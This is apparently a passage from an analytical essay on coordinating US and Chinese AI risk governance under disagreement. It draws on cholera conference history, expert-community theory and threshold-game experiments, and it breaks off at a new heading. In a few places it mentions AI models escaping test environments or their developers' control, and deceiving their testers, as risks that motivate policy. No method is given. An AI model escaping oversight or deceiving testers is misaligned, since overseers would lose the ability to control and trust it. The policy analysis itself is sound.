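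Under Principle 15, a government cannot justify doing nothing about loss of control merely by pointing out that scientists have not proved it will happen. A government that acts still needs some reason to think the threat exists, and it has to show that its chosen measure is worth the cost. The principle therefore gives some support to an incident channel, which is cheap, but does not settle whether to halt frontier training. It also does not require developers to prove that their models are safe, as some stronger versions of the principle would.

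The precautionary principle is less helpful when states disagree than when they are uncertain. Two governments that both think a disaster is possible can apply the principle together. But a government that is confident the danger is imaginary can accept the principle and still see no threat to apply it to. Governments can even use precaution to justify developing AI faster. American officials who think China would gain a permanent military advantage by winning the AI race could call that a serious and irreversible threat too. The principle offers no way to decide which danger deserves priority.

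### Institutions that take years to build

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act on a problem. In four years, AI models went from hardly producing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. International work can be slower still. Mengesha gives the example of the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain disease outbreaks. Countries' ability to carry out these rules has lagged behind their promises. The United States and China took more than two years after their May 2024 talks to announce even an incident channel.

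Frightened governments can move much faster than this. In the two months before the July letter, the Trump administration restricted several frontier models. Anthropic had to suspend two for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. This might suggest that states can improvise in an emergency.

Those were orders from one government to companies on its own territory, though, and Nolan reports that the administration imposed them with few rules and little transparency. Washington cannot order a Chinese ministry to take a call, so the two governments have to agree on who will answer, which events justify a call and what information each side may share, and their officials need practice.

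Delay raises the chance that a serious AI incident will happen before states have a way to handle it together. Suppose the chance of such an incident is 10% each year, and two states need two years to build a channel for handling one. The chance of getting through two years without an incident is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so if the states start now, there is a 19% chance of an incident before the channel works. If they first spend three years reaching agreement, they will have no channel for five years, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A working channel could help the two governments avoid making an incident worse, though it would not prevent one.

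The result depends heavily on the yearly risk. If the chance of an incident is only 1% a year, starting now leaves a 2% chance of one before the channel works, and waiting leaves 5%. A sceptical government might think a reduction of three percentage points justifies a telephone line but not an expensive inspection system. Delay adds far more risk if the danger is growing. If the chance is 2% in the first year and doubles every year, starting now leaves a 6% chance and waiting leaves 51%, because the states go through the most dangerous years without a channel.

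### Measures that suit every view

Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making to find measures that people with different views could accept. Analysts using this method test several policies against hundreds of plausible futures without first agreeing on a forecast. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails and prefer policies that perform reasonably well across many futures.

Even a rough version of this exercise shows that some measures address more of the risks than others. Restricting who can use a model does little against loss of control, but an incident channel helps with loss of control, biological misuse and cyberattacks. A government that considers all three unlikely might still want the channel, so that a rival does not mistake an accident for an attack.

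Many signatories of the July letter are more interested in option value, the benefit of being able to act later even if they never need to. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, does not know whether anyone will need to slow AI development but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for it. The think tank IFP divides the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone who thinks automation is a decade away could reject the first claim and still accept the third. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

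However, the option to slow down is less attractive on some views. If governments create a way to slow AI development, somebody may use it at the wrong time. A president who thinks restraint would hand the race to China therefore has a reason to oppose even the preparations. Incident notification is easier to defend to such a president because it does not affect the pace of development.

Measures that everyone accepts may also be too weak to matter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this complaint about the July letter. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He also thinks the phrase "emerging risks" is deliberately vague. Readers may think of today's models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories mean AI that replaces humanity.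 Security measures might help with the first problem, but Soares considers them futile once AI systems are seriously improving themselves.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a different criticism of Amodei, that a coalition of democracies cannot govern the risks alone if they are as large as he believes. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability, and wants a body with wider legitimacy to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would address more of the danger, but far fewer governments would accept it.

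Mengesha replies that imperfect mechanisms introduced sooner are better than perfect ones introduced later, particularly when institutions need time to learn. That is not always true. Assume the same 10% yearly chance of an incident, and compare a channel that is ready in two years but works in only half of incidents with a perfect one that takes five years. Over five years, the early channel leaves an average of 0.35 incidents without a working channel, compared with 0.5 for the late one. Over ten years, the early channel does worse, at 0.6 compared with 0.5. If the states use the early channel and replace it with the perfect one after five years, the ten-year average is 0.35.

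Weak measures are therefore most useful when states keep improving them. They can do harm if governments treat them as sufficient. Mengesha warns that organisations may file detailed emergency plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that these plans may make everyone else feel safer.

### Early mistakes and the Collingridge dilemma

Mengesha considers exchanging planned responses the cheapest way to improve coordination. A basic version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular exercises. Keeping it going costs more, because participants have to collect data and employ specialists. Without steady funding, the system decays into occasional meetings that give no early warning.

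Whether states can correct their early mistakes is a harder question. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge, is that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to choose the right controls. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and it is much harder to change.

Amodei has seen the first half of this dilemma at Anthropic. He writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of its compliance effort. The list may also miss some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own policy, but a law is much harder to change, and a treaty can be harder still because the other parties have to agree.

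His solution is to make the rules stricter as the evidence improves. When the dangers were less clear, Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence justified mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He would hold back even tougher measures but prepare to introduce them quickly. This handles the dilemma fairly well, because reporting rules give governments information that helps them write better rules later. It also means accepting that some early rules will be too weak.

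Suppose the states build their incident channel to deal with cyberattacks by governments and criminals. After three years, they realise that the main danger comes from AI agents that escape their developers' control, and that their procedures are useless for this. How much this mistake matters depends on how easily the states can change course.

| What the states do | Years until a suitable channel works | Chance of an incident before then |
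|---|---|---|
| Start now and choose the right danger | 2 | 19% |
| Wait three years and choose the right danger | 5 | 41% |
| Start now, choose the wrong danger, convert the channel in one year | 4 | 34% |
| Start now, choose the wrong danger, build a new channel in two years | 5 | 41% |
| Start now, choose the wrong danger, lose a year to resistance and then build a new channel | 6 | 47% |

If the states first choose the wrong danger but can reuse their telephone lines, staff and working relationships, they are still better off than if they had waited. If they can reuse nothing, they have wasted money but lost no time. Starting early increases the risk only when the old arrangement delays the new one, for instance because an agency defends its budget or one government refuses to reopen the text. Even with a one-year delay, starting now gives a lower overall risk as long as the states have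 at least about a 21% chance of choosing the right danger first. With a two-year delay, they need about a 34% chance.

These figures favour waiting in one respect, because they are based on the assumption that three years of discussion will lead to the right answer. They also leave out the effect of complacency. If the wrong channel makes governments careless and raises the yearly risk from 10% to 12%, the chance of an incident within five years rises to 47%, even if they replace it without delay. States can reduce both problems by giving early agreements an expiry date or a fixed review date.

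### Why Beijing saw containment

An early proposal can also do harm if a rival distrusts it. In his September essay, Amodei called for both coordination and measures aimed at China. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown could make AI safer without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Three months earlier, he had proposed a coalition of democracies that would be in a strong position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

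Beijing responded within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized fear-mongering and called for "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Another Global Times article, republished by People's Daily as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed Amodei's position to Anthropic's business interests.

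In Amodei's view, a lead over China gives American companies room to slow down without being overtaken. To Beijing, the same lead means that a joint slowdown would preserve American superiority while the chip controls made it harder for China to catch up. Disagreement about the risks makes this suspicion worse, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger will look for another motive when a company wants to slow down, and it can find an obvious one in Amodei's essay.

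The distrust extends beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his programming skills within a year but keeps working on it because other companies would carry on without him. The American signatories described much the same trap in July. Yet Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. People who agree that they are in an unwanted race can still reject a proposal because of who made it.

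Some Chinese experts took a less hostile view. An analysis from Fudan University treated Anthropic's safety message as part of the company's long-term positioning. It also correctly explained that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together and others could verify it. Three days after Amodei's essay was published, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, according to ABC News. Later that month, the two governments announced the incident channel.

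The angry response therefore did not prevent a modest agreement. An incident channel doesn't take chips away from China or change who is ahead in the race, so Beijing could accept it without accepting Amodei's motives. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries. A joint slowdown would require much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed the channel but still wanted to pair safety coordination with export controls. As long as the two are paired, Beijing has to decide whether a slowdown is worth joining while China is behind.

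## The argument that shared understanding must come first

Beijing disliked Amodei's proposed slowdown partly because China would have to accept it while behind in AI development. Some scholars of international cooperation would expect such a quarrel whenever governments disagree about how a danger works. Every serious safety measure burdens someone, and governments decide who should bear that burden by asking what causes the harm. If they disagree about the cause, they will also disagree about who should bear the burden, and their talks will either stall or produce a text too vague to commit anyone.

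Suppose a safety measure would cost Arden and Belmar, the two imaginary states, 12 billion dollars in total. Arden thinks it would prevent 20 billion dollars of damage in each country, so it proposes that each side pay 6 billion. Belmar thinks the measure does nothing, and refuses. Arden could pay the whole 12 billion and still expect to come out 8 billion ahead, but it would believe it was giving Belmar 20 billion dollars' worth of protection for free. Arden also can't tell whether Belmar's doubts are honest, because if Belmar shared Arden's fears, it could save money by hiding them. And if Arden does pay, Belmar's officials may be careless about work they consider pointless.

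States can strike a bargain without agreeing on the danger, but the more worried side has to pay for it and then hope the other side does the work properly. The argument that shared understanding must come first is weak when there is little cost to divide, as with a telephone line.

### Cholera, quarantine and trade

The main historical evidence for this view comes from the International Sanitary Conferences, a series of meetings on epidemic disease that began in Paris in 1851. Their most divisive subject was cholera, which had spread across Europe from Asia in the early 1830s. It causes severe diarrhoea that can kill a healthy adult within a day. People usually catch it from water or food contaminated with an infected person's faeces, but hardly anyone knew this at the time.

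Physicians fell roughly into two camps. Contagionists thought travellers or their belongings carried cholera from place to place. Their opponents blamed "miasma", foul air they believed rose from filth in certain weather and soil conditions. Both sides had evidence. Cholera moved along trade routes and often struck ports first, which suggested that ships brought it. Yet doctors and nurses who handled patients often stayed well, while people with no known contact with the sick fell ill. Contaminated drinking water explains both observations. The London physician John Snow proposed this explanation in 1849, and the Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini described the cholera bacterium in 1854, but neither convinced most physicians.

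A government that believed disease spread by contagion would use quarantine, holding ships, passengers and cargo in isolation before letting them land. A government that blamed miasma, or foul air, would build drains and clean the streets, and would consider quarantine a waste of time. Shipowners and merchants bore much of the cost of quarantine, while the cities that needed cleaning bore much of the cost of sanitation.

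Britain had the largest merchant fleet and traded heavily with India, where cholera was common. When its government imposed strict quarantine after the 1832 outbreak, businessmen were furious, and some called cholera a "humbug got up for the destruction of our commerce", according to War on the Rocks' *Disease and Diplomacy in the 19th Century*. Several Mediterranean states, which were closer to the routes from the East and had less shipping to lose, preferred to keep their quarantines.

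Although merchants hated quarantine, they also hated having different rules in every port. Fidler (2001) explains in *The globalization of public health* that they pressed their governments to act internationally because national quarantines cost them money without stopping the disease. Howland (2016) likewise treats the conferences as a network meant to streamline trade.

### Four decades without a lasting treaty

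In 1851, twelve states each sent a physician and a diplomat to a six-month conference in Paris. The British and Austrian physicians argued that quarantine was useless against cholera, while delegates from Spain and several Italian states defended it. The conference produced a convention with 137 articles of regulations attached. Only France, Sardinia and Portugal ratified it, and the last two later withdrew.

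Governments sent diplomats but no physicians to the second conference, in 1859, hoping to settle the matter without a medical debate. The diplomats' draft never took effect either.

In 1865 cholera broke out among pilgrims at Mecca, and steamships carried it to Egypt and on to Europe. Frightened governments met in Constantinople the next year, and nearly all the delegates concluded that cholera came from India and that travellers spread it. At Vienna in 1874 they agreed unanimously that people could transmit it, but they still could not agree on how to stop it. Some states wanted to inspect ships and isolate only the sick, and others wanted to keep full quarantine. The conference approved both and let each government choose. A conference in Washington in 1881, mainly about yellow fever, also ended without a treaty.

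Robert Koch, a German bacteriologist, went to Egypt in 1883 to study a cholera epidemic and followed the disease to India. Early in 1884 he reported that he had isolated the bacterium, which he had found in patients and in a Calcutta water tank that victims had used. Koch attended the next conference, in Rome in 1885, but British delegates would not accept his conclusions. The meeting broke up amid a dispute over the inspection of British ships in the Suez Canal.

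The first convention to take lasting effect was agreed in Venice in 1892. It covered only cholera, and only ships using the Suez Canal. Officials would sort ships by whether anyone on board had had cholera and how recently, so healthy ships no longer had to wait as long as infected ones. Later that year cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg, and neighbouring countries hurriedly restricted trade and travel. At Dresden in 1893, governments promised to notify one another of outbreaks and accepted limits on the restrictions they could impose in response. They merged this and three other conventions into one in 1903, and in 1907 they agreed to set up a permanent office in Paris.

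### Cooper's lesson and its limits

In his chapter of *Can Nations Agree?* (1989), the economist Richard Cooper argued from this history that governments are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the costs are plain, the benefits are uncertain and the parties disagree sharply about how actions lead to results. Once Koch and others had shown how diseases spread, governments could see what each measure would achieve, and agreement followed.

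Cooper's real subject was economic policy. In the 1980s, people were urging the big economies to coordinate their budgets and interest rates, though economists disagreed about what these policies would do abroad. In a passage quoted on the blog of CERF, an economic forecasting centre, he wrote that nineteenth-century epidemiology was "much like economics in the twentieth century". Experts in both fields had many theories and few chances to run controlled experiments. The same is true of experts on loss of control over AI, at least in its catastrophic forms.

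Cooper is right that better science helped. Fidler also says germ theory let diplomats write better-informed rules. Under the Venice system, officials treated a ship according to when it last had a case of cholera, which they could do only if they thought the disease passed between people and knew roughly how long it took to appear.

The dates fit Cooper's account less well. Delegates agreed in 1874 that people transmitted cholera, but they took another 18 years to produce a lasting convention. The Rome conference still failed a year after Koch's discovery. If a shared view of the cause had been the only thing missing, governments should have reached agreement sooner. A defender of Cooper could reply that "people transmit it" was too vague to choose between inspection and quarantine, and that the delegates needed to know about the bacterium and contaminated water. That is a fair point, but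 it means states may need a very detailed shared understanding, which would be discouraging for AI.

Commercial interests changed too. Steamships and the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, cut the voyage from India to Europe from months to weeks, so a quarantine of fixed length took up a much larger share of the journey. Britain, whose ships made up most of the canal's traffic, had a strong reason to resist quarantine. By 1892, inspection and disinfection could control cholera without holding every ship, and the Venice rules let healthy British vessels through. Germ theory made this compromise easier to design, but the compromise also cost Britain less than the earlier proposals.

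Interests could even influence what officials believed. The historian Sheldon Watts describes J. M. Cuningham, a British medical official in India who ran a successful campaign of forceful measures against cholera in 1867 but later attacked medical officers who favoured such measures. W. C. Maclean, a professor at the army medical school at Netley, concluded in 1886 that "political considerations" had influenced Cuningham. Maclean was a critic and could not know Cuningham's motives for certain. Still, the government continued to trust Cuningham and sent him to represent India at the Paris conference of 1894, ten years after Koch's announcement. If a government can choose experts who suit its trade policy, scientific disagreement may partly result from the political dispute.

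A series of conferences on money in the same period provides similar evidence. *International Policy Coordination* (Eichengreen, 2011) describes how 20 states met in Paris in 1867 to choose a common monetary standard. Britain wanted gold. French financiers wanted to keep using both gold and silver, partly because they earned money by trading one for the other, while French merchants preferred gold because Britain used it. A trade treaty with Britain in 1860 had given more French businesses a stake in foreign commerce. This strengthened the interests in favour of gold, and France changed sides without any new discovery about how money worked. The agreement did not last long, because France and Prussia went to war in 1870.

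If cooperation includes more than treaties, states were cooperating on cholera before they agreed on its cause. The Ottoman Empire set up a health council in Constantinople in the late 1830s, in which foreign representatives sat alongside Ottoman officials. It received reports from 63 agencies, according to Ersoy, Gungor and Akpinar in *International Sanitary Conferences from the Ottoman perspective (1851–1938)*, who also mention an 1845 meeting in Vienna about quarantine. A similar board worked in Alexandria. An official could report cholera deaths in a port without knowing whether a germ or foul air caused them.

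Cooper's later work leaves room for some cooperation before states agree on the risks. In *International policy coordination*, he treats coordination as an especially strong form of cooperation and lists easier forms that governments practise routinely. They can start by exchanging information, then standardise it so that others can compare it. He also thinks that people overlook successful cooperation, such as air traffic control, because it works so well. His lesson from the sanitary conferences is therefore much more convincing for quarantine rules than for the exchange of reports.

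The failed conferences may also have helped the later ones succeed. Delegates spent decades comparing rules and learning what other governments would refuse. The Vienna conference proposed a permanent international commission on epidemics in 1874, long before governments created the Paris office. It is impossible to know whether the Venice conference would have come as soon or gone as well without those earlier meetings. But if the early talks did help, a government that waited for scientific agreement before sending delegates would have slowed the process.

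Waiting also led to deaths. Cholera returned to Europe several times between the first Paris conference and the Venice convention, though better rules would not have prevented every outbreak.

### How experts change what governments want

Cooper's account doesn't explain how a scientific discovery comes to shape a government's negotiating position. The political scientist Peter Haas gives the best-known answer in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They may come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists.

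Haas thinks such networks become influential when officials don't know what is in their country's interest. A minister may want to protect the public and the economy but not know which policy would, especially if the result depends on what other countries choose. The minister turns to experts, who explain how the problem works and which policies might help. If experts in several capitals give similar advice, their governments may start to want compatible things. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas can outlast the political conditions that first made governments listen.

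The sanitary conferences fit this argument fairly well. The physicians of 1851 all wanted to prevent epidemics, but they disagreed about the causes and about what counted as proof, so they could not give their governments common advice. By the 1890s most bacteriologists agreed on both, and governments could build rules around their work.

Haas also says that officials need experts to explain how a process works, how it is connected to other processes and what would probably happen if officials intervened, rather than to estimate the probability of a particular event. On this view, the surveys that give a percentage chance of an AI catastrophe are of limited use in bringing governments together. A convincing demonstration of how a model comes to deceive its testers, and of which training methods prevent this, would help more.

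AI safety researchers only partly meet Haas's definition. Many share a concern about catastrophe, and the July letter gave its signatories a modest policy project. They disagree much more about causes and evidence, as Soares's objections to the letter showed. A government could find a respected expert to support almost any position, much as Britain could in 1885. International scientific panels on AI might narrow these differences, but only if the governments that matter listen.

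Agreement among experts is not always enough. Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states strongly affects whether governments follow expert advice. He cites John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped Britain and the United States plan the postwar economy, which found that expert agreement could shape policy only in areas away from political conflict. Eichengreen makes a similar point about the Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from many countries work on common standards. The committee benefits from its members' shared training and the dullness of its subject, but the banking industry lobbied hard when the committee's rules threatened bank profits.

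Eichengreen adds that cooperation is easier when it has established procedures and preserves existing policies, and when the countries are generally on good terms. An American-Chinese limit on frontier training would have none of these advantages. A technical exchange about how to test models would at least keep the conversation among specialists.

Expert communities can also split. Eichengreen describes American economists who could not agree on what was wrong with the economy or how to fix it. In finance, one school worried about banks that were too big to fail, while another worried about hedge funds and money laundering. If American and Chinese AI experts formed two such schools, each might make its own government more certain of its view, making agreement between the governments less likely.

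Another danger is that the experts agree but are wrong. Haas notes that a common understanding can have serious unintended consequences, and cites Stephen Van Evera's work on the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War. European military planners widely believed that whoever attacked first would have a large advantage. This shared belief made them quicker to mobilize and made war more likely.

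His theory is also difficult to test because researchers may be tempted to call a group of experts an epistemic community only after it has succeeded. Scholars sometimes disagree about which groups qualify. Eichengreen calls the Basel Committee a "prototypical example", whereas Haas groups bank regulators with experts who differ in some ways from a true epistemic community. Haas and his collaborators try to avoid the hindsight problem by first describing a group's beliefs and actions, then comparing countries where such experts were active with countries where they were not. They applied this approach to subjects including whaling, food aid and nuclear arms control.

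### Nagar on what kind of technology AI is

Sarosh Nagar applies a version of the shared-understanding argument to AI in *Governments Can’t Agree on What AI Actually Is* (Foreign Policy, 2026). Most countries call for some kind of international action on AI, but little of substance happens. The commitments from the summit in India are voluntary, and governments have done little to enforce the earlier ones from Seoul. Nagar thinks an underrated reason is that governments do not agree on what AI is. Nagar accepts that conflicting interests and values, which commentators usually blame, also matter, but considers this disagreement more basic.

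Part of the disagreement is over what "AI" means. Some people use the word for chatbots, some for future superintelligence, and some for ordinary machine learning, such as spam filters. Nagar cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare this to using "vehicle" for every form of transport. Negotiators could probably solve this by naming the systems they want to regulate, as a traffic law can apply only to lorries.

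Nagar considers disagreement about the speed and scale of change more important. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect, mostly in certain office jobs and over decades. Amodei expects AI to transform nearly everything very quickly. Officials who agree with Acemoglu will want to protect workers and deal with faulty products, and they will have plenty of time. Officials who agree with Amodei will want emergency powers over a handful of companies.

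These views also assign the costs to different parties, as the theories of cholera did. If the danger lies in a few frontier models, American and Chinese developers bear most of the burden. If it lies in how millions of people use ordinary systems, every country has to pay for inspectors, training and better protection for its hospitals and power grids. Countries that import AI therefore have a financial reason to prefer the first account, and exporters have one to prefer the second.

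Nagar's explanation has the same problem as Cooper's, because it is hard to separate what governments believe from what suits them. People with similar expectations of AI can still distrust each other, as Liu of DeepSeek distrusts Anthropic. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September even though their official texts used different names for the technology.

A supporter of Nagar could answer that the channel is the kind of empty text the argument predicts. By several accounts it is an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts behind it, as Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. The best test will be whether anyone uses it. If one government reports a serious incident and the other responds usefully, they will have coordinated without agreeing on what AI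 is. Nagar will have been right about even this modest measure if they instead spend the first emergency arguing over whether it counts as one.

### A Tsinghua scholar's case for competing definitions

Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) offered a reply to this kind of argument eight months before Nagar's article appeared. In it, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy asks why experts keep identifying common dangers at conferences while their countries go on competing. The scholar answers that defining AI risk has itself become a form of competition, because a country that gets others to accept its definition as "scientific consensus" gains influence over the rules.

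According to the scholar, the United States emphasizes existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies essential partners in controlling that risk. Europe emphasizes ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can use its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which supports its case against Western dominance. The description of the United States fits its AI companies better than Trump, who dismisses predictions of disaster. But it is plausible that states describe AI risk in ways that serve their interests, and the story of Cuningham suggests that this also happens outside AI.

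If the scholar is right, waiting for agreement is a mistake, because more research will not end a dispute that governments have reasons to continue. The scholar considers a unified framework for AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary" and argues that countries should instead try different approaches in "competitive governance laboratories" and see which ones work. Countries would then learn collectively as they competed over definitions.

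Something similar happened with cholera. Britain increasingly relied on inspecting ships and isolating the sick, while other countries kept longer quarantines. When cholera struck Hamburg in 1892, Britain avoided a major epidemic despite its heavy trade with the infected port. Britain's experience gave other governments a practical reason to take inspection seriously at the Dresden sanitary conference the following year.

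The approach is less suitable for disasters too large to learn from. For those, governments would have to compare near misses and tests, and would need to hear about the ones abroad.

Yang recommends an early-warning system like those health authorities use for disease. A hotline between two capitals suits nuclear arsenals, which belong to a few states and are kept in known places. AI models spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. An incident involving one of these models could begin in a country with no hotline to Washington or Beijing.

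Such a system would let governments keep their competing theories of AI risk, as long as they recorded incidents in a comparable way.

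## What models and experiments say about cooperating under uncertainty

The cholera conferences cannot show how much missing knowledge delayed a treaty, because commercial interests changed during the same decades as the science. In a laboratory, researchers can hold people's interests fixed and change only what those people know. Economists who study climate treaties have done this with a simple game about avoiding a shared disaster. The results depend heavily on what the players are unsure about.

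### The threshold game

In a threshold game, players contribute to a common effort, and all of them suffer a loss if the total falls short of a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran this game with groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05, so the net cost of contributing a €1 chip was €0.95. If the group missed the threshold, every player lost €15.

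If all ten players know that the threshold is 150 chips and each expects the others to contribute 15 apiece, each does best by contributing 15 too. Those ten cheap chips and five expensive ones have a net cost of €5.25, while holding back even one chip means losing €15. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

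Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium because one person with 20 chips cannot reach 150 alone. The players still have to trust one another to aim for the better outcome, but nobody gains by cheating once they do.

Now let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, and let the group aim for the top of the range to be safe. If one player withholds a chip, the chance that this chip would have made the difference is 1/R, so the player's expected loss is X/R. Cooperation holds only if

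net cost of a chip ≤ X/R

With these prices, that means a range of no more than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, R is 10 and withholding a chip costs a player €1.50 on average, more than the €0.95 it saves, so no one has a reason to withhold. If it lies between 140 and 160, the expected loss is only €0.75, so a player who withholds a chip gains €0.20. The other nine lose €0.80 each, or €7.20 in total, but they have the same incentive to withhold. If all ten act on it, contributions fall to zero and each player ends the game with a loss of €4. If everyone had contributed 16 chips, each would have finished with €12.

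Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, does not change the incentive to contribute for a player who cares about the average outcome. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the loss could be anything from €5 to €25, withholding a chip still costs €15 on average.

### What Barrett and Dannenberg found

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had already tested this difference. Groups still cooperated when they were uncertain about the size of the loss, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. Mengesha uses these experiments to explain why AI companies take too few precautions, and writes that uncertainty about either the threshold's location or its consequences has this effect. The experiments support this claim only for the location.

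The 2014 study kept two treatments from the earlier one and added three with narrower threshold ranges. The 500 participants were students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with ten groups of ten in each treatment. They played five practice rounds with changing partners and then one round for real money. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. In treatments with an uncertain threshold, a computerised spinning wheel determined it after the students had contributed. The average threshold was 150 in every treatment.

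| Threshold in chips | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group contribution | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

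Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicted. In the 145 to 155 treatment, four of the ten groups were completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the 140 to 160 treatment, no group reached the bottom of the range, though one came within one chip of it. Ten groups per treatment is a small sample, but the differences between treatments on either side of the dividing line are too large to attribute to chance.

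The students gave more than the theory predicted. Selfish players beyond the dividing line should contribute nothing, but groups in the widest range still gave 77 chips on average, partly because the first ten chips were cheap.

As the range widened from zero to 100 chips, players' average pledge rose from 14.7 to 15.8 chips, while their average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. With the widest range, players proposed targets averaging 166 chips, more than twice what their groups contributed. Governments at an AI summit could likewise make ambitious declarations in the hope of persuading others to act.

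### Learning more during the game

Barrett and Dannenberg's students decided once, and their range never changed, whereas governments watch one another for years and may learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six, which they report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund each round. If the fund fell short, all six lost 90% of the money they had left.

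Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these less informed groups learned without warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

Nine out of ten groups raised at least $120 when they knew the threshold, compared with three when they knew only the original range, four after the wide warning and seven after the narrow one. The difference between three and seven could be due to chance, though the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Even after the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups raised the $132 needed to be completely safe, or $22 per player.

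The level of uncertainty at which cooperation fails depends on the costs and losses involved, so no single percentage applies to every case. A warning that put the threshold within 10% of $120 helped in one game, but Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed every time with a threshold within 7% of 150 chips in another game, which had different costs and losses. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people contribute more towards an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

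### Cheap measures and unequal beliefs

The formula gives some support to starting with measures that require little from states, since these can be worth taking even under great uncertainty. When the range is 100 chips wide, X/R is €0.15, which is far less than the net cost of an expensive chip but three times the €0.05 net cost of a cheap one. But ten players with ten cheap chips each can raise only 100 chips, which left no chance of avoiding the loss in the widest range. An incident channel may similarly be easy to justify but too little to prevent a catastrophe without measures that require more from states.

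Everybody in these experiments heard the same range from the same experimenter. States that disagree about AI have no common range, and the game can illustrate how this hinders cooperation. Suppose five of the ten players believe that the threshold lies between 145 and 155, while the other five believe it lies between 100 and 200. The second five will hold back their expensive chips because they expect each to bring only €0.15 of benefit. Even if the second five contribute all their cheap chips, the first five would each have to give all 20 of their own to bring the total to 150. That would cost each of them €10 for what they consider an even chance of avoiding a €15 loss, which is worth €7.50. They would do better to hold back their expensive chips too, although a group of ten players who all shared their beliefs could have cooperated.

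Disagreement about the size of the loss hinders cooperation much less when the threshold is known. A player who expects to lose only €6 will still pay €5.25 to prevent it. This tolerance disappears when the threshold is uncertain. In the 145 to 155 treatment, contributing an expensive chip would be worth only €0.60 to a player who expected to lose €6, so the player would keep it. The 2012 result therefore gives little reason to expect cooperation between two governments that disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be, unless they at least agree on what would trigger it.

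These calculations support reaching a shared understanding first, at least for expensive measures. One remedy is for states to agree in advance on warning signs that would narrow the range.

### The veil of uncertainty

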